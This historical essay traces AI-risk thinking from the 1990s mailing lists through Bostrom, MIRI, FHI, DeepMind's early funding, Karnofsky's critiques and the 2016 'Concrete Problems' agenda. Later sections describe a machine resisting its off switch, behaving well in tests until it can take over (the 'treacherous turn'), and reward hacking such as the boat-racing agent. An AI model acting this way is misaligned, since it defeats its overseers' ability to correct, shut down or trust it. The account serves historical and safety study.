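Later accounts disagree about who originated the paperclip example and what it illustrates. The LessWrong Wiki's older entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, refers readers to Bostrom's paper. The newer entry, *paperclip maximizer*, credits Yudkowsky and reports his later explanation that the programmers in the story did not ask for paperclips. They gave the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to people. AI researchers call this an inner alignment failure, whereas in an outer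 alignment failure the programmers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 supports neither reading, because it does not explain where the goal came from. Bostrom's paper describes a mistake in designing the goal system, so the popular version, in which the programmers ask for paperclips, is at least consistent with his account.

### Astronomical Waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) asked what utilitarians should think about delays in technology. His more cautious calculation assumed that people would remain biological:

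1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars.
2. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once.
3. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10²³ possible lives.
4. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay costs about 3 × 10¹³ lives, which Bostrom rounded up to 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion.

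If computers could run human minds, he put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can probably change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the settled future would last a billion years, a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years, or 1 per cent of that time, to raise the chance of reaching it by one percentage point. His advice to build superintelligence "as soon as possible" is consistent with this, because he thought an early superintelligence would reduce the total risk.

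The lives lost through delay and through disaster both rise in proportion to the population, so its enormous size doesn't affect this comparison; only the length of the future does. If some later disaster would end the settled civilisation after 1,000 years, one percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of only ten years. Bostrom's ranking of safety far above speed therefore depends on civilisation becoming very secure once it has spread among the stars.

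### Leslie's earlier survey

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, had already surveyed the ways humanity might end in *The End of the World* (1996). Bostrom called the book excellent, referred readers to it for several of his bangs and for the ethics of extinction, and thanked Leslie for comments on his own paper. Leslie's subtitle gave his subject as "the science and ethics of human extinction", to which Bostrom added futures in which people or their successors survive but fall far short of what they might have become.

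They also disagreed about the doomsday argument, which Leslie defended. It assumes that people should think of themselves as random members of everyone who will ever live. Suppose that about 60 billion people have been born so far, and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random person has a 30 per cent chance of being among the first 60 billion if the total is small, but only a 0.03 per cent chance if it is large. Being this early is therefore a thousand times as likely with the smaller total, which would mean that humanity dies out sooner. Someone who first gave the small total a 1 per cent chance should now give it about 91 per cent.

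Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 30 per cent, partly because of this argument. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory, but that humanity's real situation did not meet some of the conditions for applying it. He arrived at a similar figure without using it, though for a wider class of disasters and with no time limit.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that people who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is bad only for those alive when it happens. Bostrom answered in *Astronomical Waste* that sudden extinction would still deprive about six billion people of an average of perhaps 40 years each, or 240 billion years of life. He accepted that preventing it would then be very important but would not outweigh everything else, since poverty and disease also destroy life on a vast scale. Living people would have far more to lose if they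 had a real chance of reaching a future with very long lives, but how soon that future arrived would then matter to them as well as safety. Safety therefore has overwhelming priority only if possible future lives count.

Bostrom stated that his definition of a bang assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. A pessimist such as Schopenhauer might object that it would be better if nobody existed, and Bostrom did not try to refute this.

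Large numbers can also make very doubtful projects look attractive. If 10²³ people lived in each century for a billion years, there would be 10³⁰ lives in total. Reducing the risk of losing that future by one part in a billion billion would save an expected 10¹² lives, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. Nobody can measure such a small effect, so almost anyone could claim that their favourite cause has one.

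Bostrom called maxipok only a rule of thumb, and he thought the risks were large, so his case did not depend on tiny probabilities. But a donor has to know how much a particular project would reduce the risk, and there may be little anyone can do about a large risk. Bostrom answered that the field was so neglected that a little money would achieve a lot. He wrote that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks, and that a million dollars could make "a vast difference" to the amount of research. That was probably true, but he could not show how much the extra research would reduce the risks.

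## From mailing lists to institutes, 2004–2010

The Singularity Institute had far less money than the million dollars Bostrom had mentioned. *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopedia article reposted on a blog, reports that a three-month appeal in 2004 raised $35,000. In early 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where Yudkowsky had long expected to find rich donors, but Bostrom found a rich donor before the institute did.

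### James Martin's gift to Oxford

In 2005 James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom had a postdoctoral post in the philosophy faculty, and a small part of the money paid for his Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It opened that November with enough funding to employ a few people for three years.

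Ough gives two accounts of the gift. In the first, Bostrom had already come across Martin when he heard from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, that Martin planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. In the second, which FHI staff like to tell, the university seated the two men together at a dinner, and Bostrom's talk of existential risk left Martin "blown away". Bostrom can't remember which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013, so the dinner story remains hearsay.

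Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's closing report, that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. One was Sandberg himself, whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians. Ough writes that Sandberg had a desk at FHI in January 2006, while his University of Oxford staff page, *Anders Sandberg*, lists him at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics until 2007. Both can be true because FHI and the centre shared offices and a research grant. Ough also counts Drexler among the early hires. Hanson became a research associate, and Yudkowsky stayed in California.

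The European Union funded FHI's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008, and Sandberg and his colleagues worked on drugs and other means of improving thought. FHI members worried about AI, but it became a central subject only after Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI grew longer than he had planned.

Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg admits that some of this work served mainly to satisfy grants. Bostrom had wanted freedom from academic routine, but the institute had so little private money that his researchers had to write papers that outside academics would consider respectable. This may have helped him, because an Oxford philosopher with a publication list could raise the subject of extinction in places where people on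 a mailing list could not.

### Thiel and the Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute's main patron was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital. In February 2006 the institute completed a $200,000 appeal in which Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000, so half the total was probably his. The institute planned to spend the money on full-time staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford University.

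That conference, the first Singularity Summit, took place on 13 May 2006. Admission was free. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the announcement to SL4 in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* and told members to hurry because seats were going fast. Thiel moderated the conference with Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director. The sponsors included Clarium and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student chapter of the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom, More, Drexler and Yudkowsky spoke, as did people from outside their circle, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the writer Bill McKibben, who appeared from Maine as a life-size projection.

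The keynote speaker, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must seem human in a typed conversation. In his talk he asked whether the Singularity would be a soft or a hard takeoff. He soon joined the institute's board. Yudkowsky spoke about shaping an intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. Most of the audience would have heard Kurzweil's dates and Yudkowsky's warnings on the same day.

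The Summit became annual. In 2007 it moved to San Francisco, lasted two days and cost $50 to attend, according to Emerson's (2007) post to SL4, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. Goertzel called his talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". Yudkowsky spoke on the difficulty of Friendly AI, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro on self-improving machines. Omohundro made a case for what Yudkowsky had in 2001 called convergent subgoals. The event came to attract more than 800 people, according to MIRI's own account in *Singularity Summit*.

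Thiel kept giving to the Singularity Institute, and in May 2007 Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* reported a $400,000 matching appeal with his backing. He may not have been the only backer, because the institute thanked "matching fund donors" in its announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*. In late 2010 he invited wealthy guests to support eight organisations, among them the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute and Humanity+, the renamed World Transhumanist Association. He offered to match up to $1,000 from each guest for each organisation. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* gives a guess of 200 guests, which would put his maximum contribution at about $1.6 million, or $200,000 for each organisation.

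The best record of the institute's finances comes from Holden Karnofsky, a sceptic and co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who interviewed its staff in early 2011. According to his notes (Karnofsky, 2011), the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. Its income over the previous year was $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000, or between a third and a half. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000.

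Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could threaten human existence, but he doubted that this institute could do much about it. He noted that many impressive people had spoken at its Summits but few had endorsed its mission or its ability to achieve it. He suggested that people with rare insight into AI should be able to prove it on harmless problems such as speech recognition or translation. The staff answered that publishing generally useful AI methods might help someone else build a dangerous machine first. Their caution was consistent with their beliefs, but it gave outsiders no easy way to tell whether the institute had any dangerous knowledge.

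### List arguments in an academic book

Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, in 2008. Most of its chapters concerned dangers that already had specialists, such as asteroids and nuclear war. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, contributed two chapters. He also spoke at a conference FHI held on the subject that year.

Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, whose draft had restarted the quarrel with Hibbard, collected several years of arguments from the mailing lists. It included what he called the giant cheesecake fallacy, which is to conclude that the future will contain enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build one the size of a city. That follows only if the superintelligence would also want to build them. He argued that people made the same mistake when they assumed that a superintelligence would cure all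 diseases, or exterminate humanity, just because it could. In the chapter's best-known sentence, the AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

The other chapter was about errors of judgement. It describes an experiment in which researchers asked three groups of people how much they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People offered only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds, apparently because they pictured a single oily bird and based their offer on how they felt about it. Yudkowsky thought people misjudged extinction in the same way, since nobody's feelings scale up to billions of deaths.

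He also described a study in which professional forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Forecasters asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher figure than those asked about a break for any reason. The combination cannot be more likely, because every case of it is also a case of a break. The added detail made the story more vivid, and so easier to believe.

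This lesson also counts against Yudkowsky. A story in which a small team writes a seed AI, which then rewrites itself in a week, invents nanotechnology and kills everyone, comes true only if all four steps happen. If each had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole story would have a 24 per cent chance. He could reply that many stories end in the same disaster, and that their combined probability matters more than that of any single one. That is right, but it requires separate estimates for the other stories.

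### From lists to blogs

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog connected with FHI. Hanson and Yudkowsky became its main writers. Blog posts had permanent addresses and could link to earlier posts, so a writer could build on an argument without repeating it, which had been almost impossible on SL4. From 2007 Yudkowsky posted nearly every day for about two years. Readers called these essays "the Sequences". A minority of the essays were about AI, and the rest dealt with probability, evidence, evolution, self-deception and the meaning of words.

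Yudkowsky believed that an AI might destroy the world, but he wrote about reasoning, partly because explaining the danger directly kept failing. In "Expecting Short Inferential Distances" (2007), he argued that people can follow a claim one step beyond what they already believe, but that a claim several steps away sounds absurd, however good the argument. A newcomer to Friendly AI had to accept that intelligence does not bring kindness, that a machine does not inherit human feelings and that a goal can fit every example and still be wrong. On the mailing lists, he had defended all three ideas at once to people who had never encountered them.

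Another reason was recruitment. In "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes" (2009), he wrote openly that some causes, of which his was one, need supporters who are slightly more rational than usual, because the case for those causes is hard to see.

The third reason was that Yudkowsky did not think trial and error would solve the technical problem. A programmer with a bad theory of Friendly AI might see nothing wrong until it was too late, so whoever did the work would have to catch the mistake by thought alone. Yudkowsky believed he had narrowly managed to do this with his own plans of the 1990s. He therefore wanted people with unusually good habits of reasoning before he wanted a large research team.

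Essays would not necessarily produce such people. Yudkowsky had warned in 2007 that knowing about biases can do harm, because a clever reader may notice them only in opponents. A community that learned to reason from one author was also likely to adopt his opinions about AI, and its agreement with him would then be weak evidence that he was right. The programme also delayed the technical work. When Karnofsky made his notes, Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books, and the institute described itself as still laying "the basic groundwork" for a project to build a Friendly AI.

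Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, in early 2009, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Anyone could register and post on LessWrong, and readers voted each post and comment up or down. Voting replaced some of the sorting that SL4's moderators had done by hand, although it favored whatever existing readers liked.

### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it outpaced the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. The two agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that somebody should already be working on making it friendly. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful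 at less than 1 per cent, and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He pointed out that tools have always improved other tools, but that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history have greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

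The next day Hanson described someone who had come close to trying this, the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make a team better at improving its own computers. By 1968 his group could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked text, decades before most people had them. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few missing insights had held Engelbart back. He argued that good tools also need thousands of small improvements, which no isolated team can supply and which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

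Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools helped engineers write and share documents but did not improve the most important part of the process, the engineers' brains. If a team spends a tenth of its time on documents, a tool that makes this work instantaneous speeds the team up by only 11 per cent. An AI that improves its own ability to design would also speed up the rest of the work, or at least most of it.

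The same arithmetic can support Hanson's position. If half of an AI's progress depends on new chips, outside data and other people's software, then even infinitely fast thinking will only double its speed of improvement. The debate was largely about how much of a mind's improvement can happen inside the mind itself.

Hanson used the arrival of farming and of industry as historical comparisons. Growth became far faster each time, but no single village or factory took over the world. Neighbours copied what worked, bought it or sold supplies to those who had it. On 16 November he listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead grows if early wins make later ones easier or if success depends on a few crucial design choices, and shrinks if competitors share standards and learn one another's secrets. He thought information leaked much more easily than it had at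 the origin of life, when one form apparently eliminated all trace of its rivals.

Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. His preferred comparisons were the first self-copying molecule and the human brain. Natural selection had worked on the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees in much the same way for millions of years, yet a brain three or four times as large, with some design changes, had enabled humans to reach the Moon. He took this as evidence that improvements to a mind need not bring diminishing returns. He also argued that evolution had not become better at designing brains as they grew, whereas an AI would become better at improving itself as its intelligence increased.

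He also drew a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, in which each split atom led on average to slightly more than one further split. If that figure is 0.9994, the reaction dies away, but if it is 1.0006, the reaction doubles about every 1,150 steps as long as nothing interferes. A tiny change can therefore make a slow process explosive, and someone who had watched only the slow stage would have no warning.

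Hanson thought the comparison left out too much. A real economy contains dozens of loops in which one improvement speeds up another, but diminishing returns and bottlenecks hold them all back, so growth is usually steady and exponential. A model that includes only two factors that help each other can produce a curve that shoots up to infinity. He also thought that a mind's power lay mostly in the many particular things it knew, so he admired Cyc, a project in which Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, had people enter common-sense facts by hand for decades. If minds grow mainly by accumulating such content, AI projects will buy and borrow from one another, whereas one project can pull ahead alone if, as Yudkowsky believed, minds grow mainly through better architecture.

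A weakness of Hanson's examples is that farmers could learn from their neighbours because they belonged to the same species, whereas chimpanzees learned nothing useful from human farmers. Yudkowsky used only two examples, and he chose them because they fitted his argument. Neither man could show that his precedents were the right ones for AI.

At the end of their exchange, in December, Hanson complained that he could find little argument at the centre of Yudkowsky's case. He guessed that an AI would need about 60 doublings of its ability to go from insignificance to world domination, or one every three hours if it took a week. Yudkowsky replied with a list of his beliefs, mostly without his reasons, and said that his case would hold even if the rise took two years.

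Sixty doublings in two years is one every 12 days. Hanson thought an economy of uploads might double every month or sooner, so by the end the two were closer on speed than they seemed. They mainly disagreed about who would share in the growth. Hanson expected many owners and many machines, trading under common laws, and worried that preparing for a single winner would encourage people to fight to become it. Yudkowsky expected a single winner whatever people preferred, so he thought only the winner's values mattered.

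Neither persuaded the other. They debated again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on the question in 2013. The book's postscript begins with a point they agreed on, that people should arrange to have their bodies frozen.

### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, had posted to the Extropians list during its discussion of Vinge in September 1998. Goertzel recalls that Legg also worked for him at Webmind around that time, and credits him with suggesting the name "artificial general intelligence". Legg then took a doctorate at the University of Lugano under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. According to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*, he finished his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", in 2008 and won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch.

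Legg and Hutter had proposed a way to define the intelligence of any agent, human or machine. The agent's score is a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect to earn in every environment that a computer program could generate. Each environment has the weight 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. Simple environments therefore count for most, but an agent must cope with very many environments to score well. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

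The definition does not depend on what the reward is for. An agent that earns its reward by making paperclips can score as highly as one that earns it by curing diseases, which expresses Bostrom's separation of intelligence from goodness in mathematical form. Legg saw the implication, and he ended his thesis by comparing a superintelligent machine to something near absolute power and urging people to prepare for it.

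Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer, while working as a research associate at a neuroscience unit at University College London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. In a conversation reported by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the plan was to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else".

Part of the link with the Singularity Institute is well documented. The programme of the 2010 Summit, held in San Francisco that August, lists talks by Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning and by Legg on universal measures of intelligence, as well as a panel that included Legg, Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Thiel had co-founded the Summit and was the institute's largest donor.

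The accounts of their dealings with Thiel are later recollections. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's home, knowing that Thiel loved chess. He remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel invited him back the next day with Legg and Suleyman, and later invested about $2.25 million. In 2017, Hassabis had told an audience that Thiel decided to invest during their first meeting.

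Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares claim some of the responsibility. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that their institute introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference it organised, and they list this among effects they regard with "ambivalence or regret". The party may have been part of the conference, so the accounts need not conflict. But Hassabis also says that he had prepared for the meeting for a year. If so, he already planned to approach Thiel, and the institute gave him the opportunity. DeepMind might therefore have existed without the Summit.

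Thiel invested about nine times as much in DeepMind as he gave the Singularity Institute in a year, and the money went to people who meant to build the machine that the institute wanted to make safe before anyone built it. According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis, Thiel liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in it, and he stopped investing by late 2012, when it had become expensive and mainstream.

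Accounts of DeepMind's beginnings often name Thiel alongside Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and another supporter of the institute. *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* includes a correction, evidently by Tallinn himself, saying that he took no part in the first investment round. His fund joined the next two rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

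## AI safety moves into machine learning, 2011–2026

For its first 12 years the Singularity Institute mostly looked for supporters. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, acknowledged this in the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* and told donors that its community was now large enough to supply researchers. He summed up the change as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation, had taken over the institute's courses in reasoning, and the institute was selling its annual Summit.

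Sources date the sale and the change of name differently because they happened in stages. Singularity University (2012), a Californian training organisation that Ray Kurzweil had co-founded, announced on 6 December 2012 that it had bought the conference, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and web address. The institute therefore needed a new name, which MIRI (2013) announced on 30 January 2013. An academic history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), dates the renaming to 2012, when the institute had agreed to drop its old name but had not yet announced the new one.

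The institute had asked researchers about possible names. Some replied that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", so the institute chose a name that could belong to a university department. Timelines' wiki history, *Timeline of AI safety*, dates the start of the field's "separation from transhumanism" to 2013. At MIRI the separation was at first a matter of branding, since Yudkowsky stayed and the announcement described the mission as unchanged.

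The work had changed by November 2012, when four people, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, spent a week on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. They estimated that their result was enough for one to three papers. The newsletter also announced that Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky's old opponent on SL4, had won the institute's $1,000 prize for work on safe AI and become a research associate.

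### Karnofsky's objections

GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky had been sceptical of the institute since at least 2010. In May 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published his full case against it on LessWrong, where its supporters would read it. He made three main objections to the theory:

1. Even if a hundred brilliant people had checked a proof that an AI was Friendly, he put the chance of disaster on switching it on above 90 per cent. The proof might contain a mistake, or the AI might have a faulty picture of the world. Nobody would have tested the theory first.
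2. The institute assumed that a powerful AI would be an "agent", which works out the best action and carries it out. Ordinary software is usually a "tool", which works out the best action and shows it to the user. Google Maps scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver can ignore it.
3. The institute's scenario required a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

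If the first and third estimates are independent, the chance that the theory would both matter and work is less than 1 per cent. But Karnofsky conceded that he had no tight argument for the first estimate, and he gave little more support for the third.

Yudkowsky replied that people could not safely check a plan produced by a mind much better at planning than theirs. This objection is strong for a plan to cure cancer with new molecular machines but weak for a driving route. In cases between these, a tool's safety depends on how well its user understands the answer. Karnofsky also granted that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought anyone that reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too.

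He was just as hard on the organisation. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He still saw neither the expert endorsements he had asked about in 2011 nor any impressive achievements to support the institute's claim to unusual rationality. Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing.

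### What *Superintelligence* took from the lists

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Most of its central arguments had been on the mailing lists for a decade or more, although few of its readers would have known:

| Argument in the book | Earlier version | What Bostrom added |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis: almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence | Bostrom's park benches (1998); Yudkowsky from 2001 | A name, and a definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends |
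| Instrumental convergence: most goals give a machine reason to survive and gather resources | Yudkowsky's convergent subgoals (2001); Omohundro's "drives" (2008) | A name and a more systematic account |
| Perverse instantiation: the machine does what it was told in a way nobody wanted | Smiley faces and drugged humans (2003–2006) | A series of attempted repairs, each of which fails |
| Treacherous turn: the machine behaves well until it is strong enough not to | Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard (2003) | A name, and the warning that good behaviour in tests may be poor evidence |
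| Indirect normativity: let the machine work out what people would want | Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004) | A comparison with rival proposals |

The first two names come from a 2012 paper by Bostrom. Burden and colleagues trace instrumental convergence to Omohundro and do not mention the 2001 version.

The attempts to repair the machine's goal are among the best parts of the book. If the owner of the paperclip machine asks it to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop, it can never be completely certain that it has done so, because it may have miscounted. Each recount raises the probability of success a little, so the machine turns the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. The example assumes a machine that tries to maximise a probability and has no reason to stop. Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent beings known, do not obviously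 behave like that.

Bostrom also tried to put the old dispute about takeoff into a formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the "optimisation power" applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. For example, an AI with 100 units of intelligence might do all the work of improving itself, supply effort equal to its intelligence, and need 50 units of effort for each gain of one unit a year. It would gain two units in the first year. If recalcitrance stayed at 50, its intelligence would keep growing by 2 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance rose in step with intelligence, the AI would gain only two units every year, and if recalcitrance fell, growth would be faster than exponential. Bostrom thought an explosive rise was likely. Hanson and Yudkowsky could both have accepted the formula, but it could not settle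 the dispute because nobody had measured recalcitrance.

The book also surveyed methods of control, including "tripwires", which shut a machine down if it departs from expected behaviour. Jaan Tallinn had already recommended tripwires to Karnofsky in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011).

### The 2015 letter and the money

*Superintelligence* drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and it changed Karnofsky's mind. He announced the reversal on 6 September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and explained it in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message "very similar" to MIRI's, though more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers in the field, agreed that there was a problem. The critics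 Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none of them used his distinction between tools and agents.

Until then he had assumed that experts must have strong arguments against MIRI that they had not bothered to write down. He now concluded that there were no such experts, because the question did not belong to any branch of computer science. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, and thought it might make agents easier to build than tools.

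Karnofsky's reversal owes a good deal to who was supporting the arguments, which by his own account had hardly changed. Changing his mind for that reason is defensible, since he had treated experts' silence as evidence and that silence had ended. But praise from Musk or Gates was never expert evidence, so the case for the reversal rested largely on Russell and on the weakness of the replies to the arguments.

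A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), convinced him further. Tallinn, Max Tegmark and others had founded FLI the year before. In the open letter that followed, AI researchers called for work to make AI robust and beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Wiener had asked for much the same in 1960. The wording was broad enough that people who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could sign it, and Karnofsky did not read it as an endorsement of Bostrom. Musk then gave FLI $10 million. That summer FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, many of them at universities, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Researchers could now work on AI safety with a grant and a professor's approval, without having heard of the Extropians.

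Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, helped to pay for the FLI grants. It made AI a priority in 2016, when Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years. He noted that few people at the organisations working on AI risk had much experience of mainstream AI research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, according to Timelines. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, which was about half the size of the single grant to OpenAI.

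### Routes from computer science

Some computer scientists had come to the subject on their own. In 1994, four years before the Extropians argued about Asimov's laws, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington published "The First Law of Robotics". They were building "softbots", programs that carried out a user's requests on a computer network, and asked how such a program could avoid doing harm in the process. They proposed letting the user state conditions that the program must never violate, and others that it should restore afterwards. For example, a user could bar a softbot from deleting files to free disk space unless they were backed up on tape.

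This worked in a real planning program, but someone had to list the harms in advance, the difficulty Sandberg had raised in 1998. Etzioni later became a prominent critic of fears about superintelligence. His earlier concern that software should not destroy people's files did not depend on believing in a coming Singularity.

In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone's behaviour and infers what they want. He also knew the transhumanists' arguments, since he and Peter Norvig discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI in the 2009 edition of their textbook. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

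Russell and his colleagues there studied a machine that could disable its own off switch. MIRI researchers had described the difficulty in a 2015 paper that Burden and colleagues summarise. If the machine values being switched off too little, it will resist, and if it values it too much, it will provoke people into pressing the button. The Berkeley group's answer was to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10:

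- If it acts without asking, it expects a value of 6 − 4, or 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits, and the owner stops it only when the action is bad, it expects 6.

The machine does best by leaving the switch working. The owner can make some mistakes, but if she decides wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time, the machine does better by ignoring her. A machine that is certain what she wants also gains nothing by waiting for her decision. For a similar reason, the AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001 treated a programmer's objection as evidence. The Berkeley version is much simpler, and other researchers could check the proof and vary its assumptions.

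### *Concrete Problems* and the older vocabulary

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents in machine learning, and thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence were unnecessary and often led to imprecise speculation. Their main example was a robot that cleans offices. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, treat the paper as the point where the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky became a technical agenda. Its five problems can be set beside what people had discussed on the lists:

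| Term in 2016 | What the robot might do | Nearest idea from 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | The traffic controller that runs over pedestrians |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes, if its reward is for seeing no mess | Wireheading, as in Eurisko |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because it cannot ask about every object | The AI that checks with its programmer before acting |
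| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket to see what happens | No close match |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from a factory floor that are dangerous in an office | The story of the tanks and the clouds |

The older terms came from a theory of how a programmer should design a mind, and described goals for a machine that could reason about those goals. The new terms described faults in a system that learns from data and rewards. SL4 members had argued about such failures for years without running a test, but a student could reproduce a small version of each new fault. In December 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers reported on a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program drove in circles through the same few targets, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored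 about 20 per cent more than human players.

The restatement did not fully cover Yudkowsky's worst case, a machine that understands perfectly well what its owner wants and behaves until it no longer has to. A robot can break a vase whether or not it understands what its owner wants, and the term "reward hacking" covers only part of what Yudkowsky described.

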